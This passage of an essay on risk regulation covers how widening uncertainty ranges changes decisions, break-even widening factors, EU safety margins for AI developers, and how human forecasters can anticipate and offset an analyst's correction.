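Regulators often compare a risk with a limit, and the result can depend on whether they use the median, the mean or a high percentile. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give the example of dichloromethane, a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee. The median estimate of a coffee drinker's lifetime cancer risk from it is about 0.15 in a million. They assume that the replacement process carries a risk of 8.3 in a million, so dichloromethane looks much safer by the median. But its mean risk is 21 in a million and its 95th percentile is about 27 in a million, because estimates of how strongly it causes cancer are so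 uncertain. A regulator who wants to minimise expected risk should therefore ban it, even though there is a 90% chance that it is safer than the replacement.

The ban depends on the width of the range. If an overconfident analyst had made the range half as wide on the logarithmic scale, the mean would have been about 0.5 in a million and dichloromethane would have passed easily.

Widening ranges can improve a decision, but widening them too much makes a limit useless. Suppose a regulator requires the upper end of a system's 90% range for the chance of catastrophe to stay below 1%. The table widens the ranges of three invented AI systems by different factors on the log-odds scale.

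| System | Upper end as stated | × 2 | × 4.1 | × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: median 0.1%, uncertain by a factor of 2 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 11% |
| B: median 0.1%, uncertain by a factor of 5 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 42% | 99% |
| C: median 0.01%, uncertain by a factor of 2 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.17% | 1.3% |

With the ranges as stated, all three systems pass. If the ranges are widened by a factor of 2, only system B fails, which seems right because its developers know the least about it. With a factor of 7, all three fail, and the test no longer distinguishes a system with a median risk of one in ten thousand from one that is ten times as dangerous. A factor of 7 is plausible, since the records from seven fields are consistent with a factor anywhere from about 1 to about 9 in a new field.

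The regulator could avoid choosing a factor by calculating how much widening each system can take before it fails:

break-even factor = (log-odds of limit − log-odds of median) / half-width of the range in log-odds

This gives 1.4 for system B, 3.3 for system A and 6.7 for system C. No amount of widening changes the ranking, and readers can compare each number with the record of past errors they find most relevant.

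The European Union already asks AI companies for a similar margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using a model. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must quantify a safety margin that accounts for previous gaps or limitations in their evaluations and for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards. These are specific reasons for doubt, so a company could meet the requirement without applying the same factor to every estimate.

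CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They have to set the limit in advance, so that they can't relax it just before a release, and define their risk tiers by measurable capabilities of the model. Because the tiers are based on capabilities, the margin is easier to test than a probability of catastrophe would be. A company can record how often models turned out after release to be more capable than their evaluations had indicated, and by how much, and base the next margin on that record. The company still wouldn't know how likely a given capability is to cause a catastrophe.

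### Wider ranges and the value of research

Widening a range also affects how much it seems worth spending to learn more. Economists measure this by the value of perfect information, which is how much better the outcome would be, on average, if the decision-maker knew the truth before choosing. For dichloromethane, Hammitt and Shlyakhter put it at 6.8 cancers avoided per million coffee drinkers. With the overconfident range, which is half as wide, it would be only about 0.04 per million. A regulator using the narrower range would see little point in further research and would permit the substance without it.

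Hammitt and Shlyakhter find the same pattern in 382 US energy projections for 1990. They assume that the loss from an error rises with its square, so the value of knowing the truth equals the average squared error. The actual value was 668 times what a normal curve with the stated widths implied, and still 15 times as high after excluding the 67 projections that missed by more than ten standard errors. Shlyakhter's compound curve with u = 3 came much closer, but its value was still too low by a factor of almost 50 for all the projections and about 1.5 with those 67 excluded.

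So although widening a range may lose some information, an honest wide range gives a company a reason to keep investigating, when it would have stopped if it believed a narrow one. For AI, this could be the most useful effect of widening, because people can agree to do more research more easily than they can agree on a probability.

Widening a range can sometimes make information less valuable. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a choice between a safe option that pays nothing and a gamble that pays 1 − θ², where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. The gamble beats the safe option only if θ is between −1 and 1. Once s exceeds √3, or about 1.7, the decision-maker takes the safe option, and the value of perfect information is 2/(3s), which falls as s grows. With a very wide range, research would almost certainly confirm that the gamble is bad. In most risk problems, though, the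 expected harm is roughly proportional to the uncertain quantity, so more uncertainty does make information more valuable.

### Correcting only where the doubt is

The bottom row of the engineers' table shows what an analyst can gain by treating forecasters differently. Cooke's performance weights are one way to do this, though Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that simple averages often do nearly as well as more sophisticated combinations. Weighting also can't fix an error that every expert shares. If they all give an outcome zero probability, any weighted average of their answers will too, whereas a large enough correction applied to every range would allow for it.

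An analyst can also widen only some of the ranges in a calculation. The risk estimate for dichloromethane is the product of the amount of coffee people drink, the concentration of the solvent in it and the solvent's potency as a carcinogen. Potency accounts for 83% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Doubling the width of the potency range alone raises the 95th percentile of the risk from 27 to about 2,400 in a million, while doubling the width of the consumption range alone raises it only to 34 in a million. The analyst should therefore check how well people have estimated potencies in the past, and can leave the consumption figures as they are. This takes more work than widening every range by the same factor, and it fails if the serious error is in a step that everybody considers safe.

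Studying the weakest step in an estimate can be less useful than studying one that is easier to measure. Perfect information about potency would be worth almost as much as perfect information about the whole risk. But potency is hard to measure, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter calculate that realistic experiments on the concentration would be worth about 100 times as much as realistic experiments on potency. For an AI catastrophe, the most important question may likewise be one that no experiment can settle soon.

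A forecaster can also convey doubt without changing her number. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to rounding a 12% forecast to 10%, or to "pretty unlikely", just to avoid seeming too sure. He would keep the 12% and add how resilient it is, meaning how much it would be likely to change with further thought or evidence. The forecaster might say that her estimate is 0.1% and that another month of work could easily move it to 0.02% or 0.5%. That claim can be tested within a month, unlike most claims about catastrophe. Stating resilience doesn't correct overconfidence, though, because she may misjudge the resilience of her estimate as badly as she misjudges other things.

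### Experts who expect the correction

People who expect their ranges to be widened can report narrower ones. Suppose the careful colleague believes that plus or minus 20 million is right, and knows that the analyst will multiply her range by 1.95. She can state plus or minus 10.2 million, so that the published range is the one she believes. Her stated ranges will then contain 60% of outcomes, and she will appear to need the factor of 1.95. The record alone can't show whether she is overconfident or is anticipating the correction.

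If the engineer does the same, the correction stops working. She also believes the right range is plus or minus 20 million, but her actual errors are almost twice as large as she thinks. When she states plus or minus 10.2 million, her range contains the outcome 33% of the time, so the analyst raises the factor to 3.8. She learns this and narrows her range again. Each round multiplies the factor by 1.95, and by the fifth it is about 28, while the published range never gets wider than plus or minus 20 million.

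The analyst can discourage this by scoring the ranges as the experts state them, before applying any factor. The interval score then rewards them for stating what they believe. The analyst can also ignore the stated widths and use only the errors of the central estimates, as the Federal Reserve does. Yaniv and Foster note that the size of someone's error reflects what she knows, while the ratio of error to width also reflects strategy. But people with an interest in the answer can skew their central estimates too, as transport planners apparently do.

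A forecaster of AI catastrophe could offset the correction even more easily. If she believes the chance is 0.1% and expects the analyst to halve her log-odds, she can report one in a million. The analyst couldn't detect this, because there are no outcomes to score her by, and anyone who read her uncorrected figure would think she puts the chance a thousand times lower than she does.
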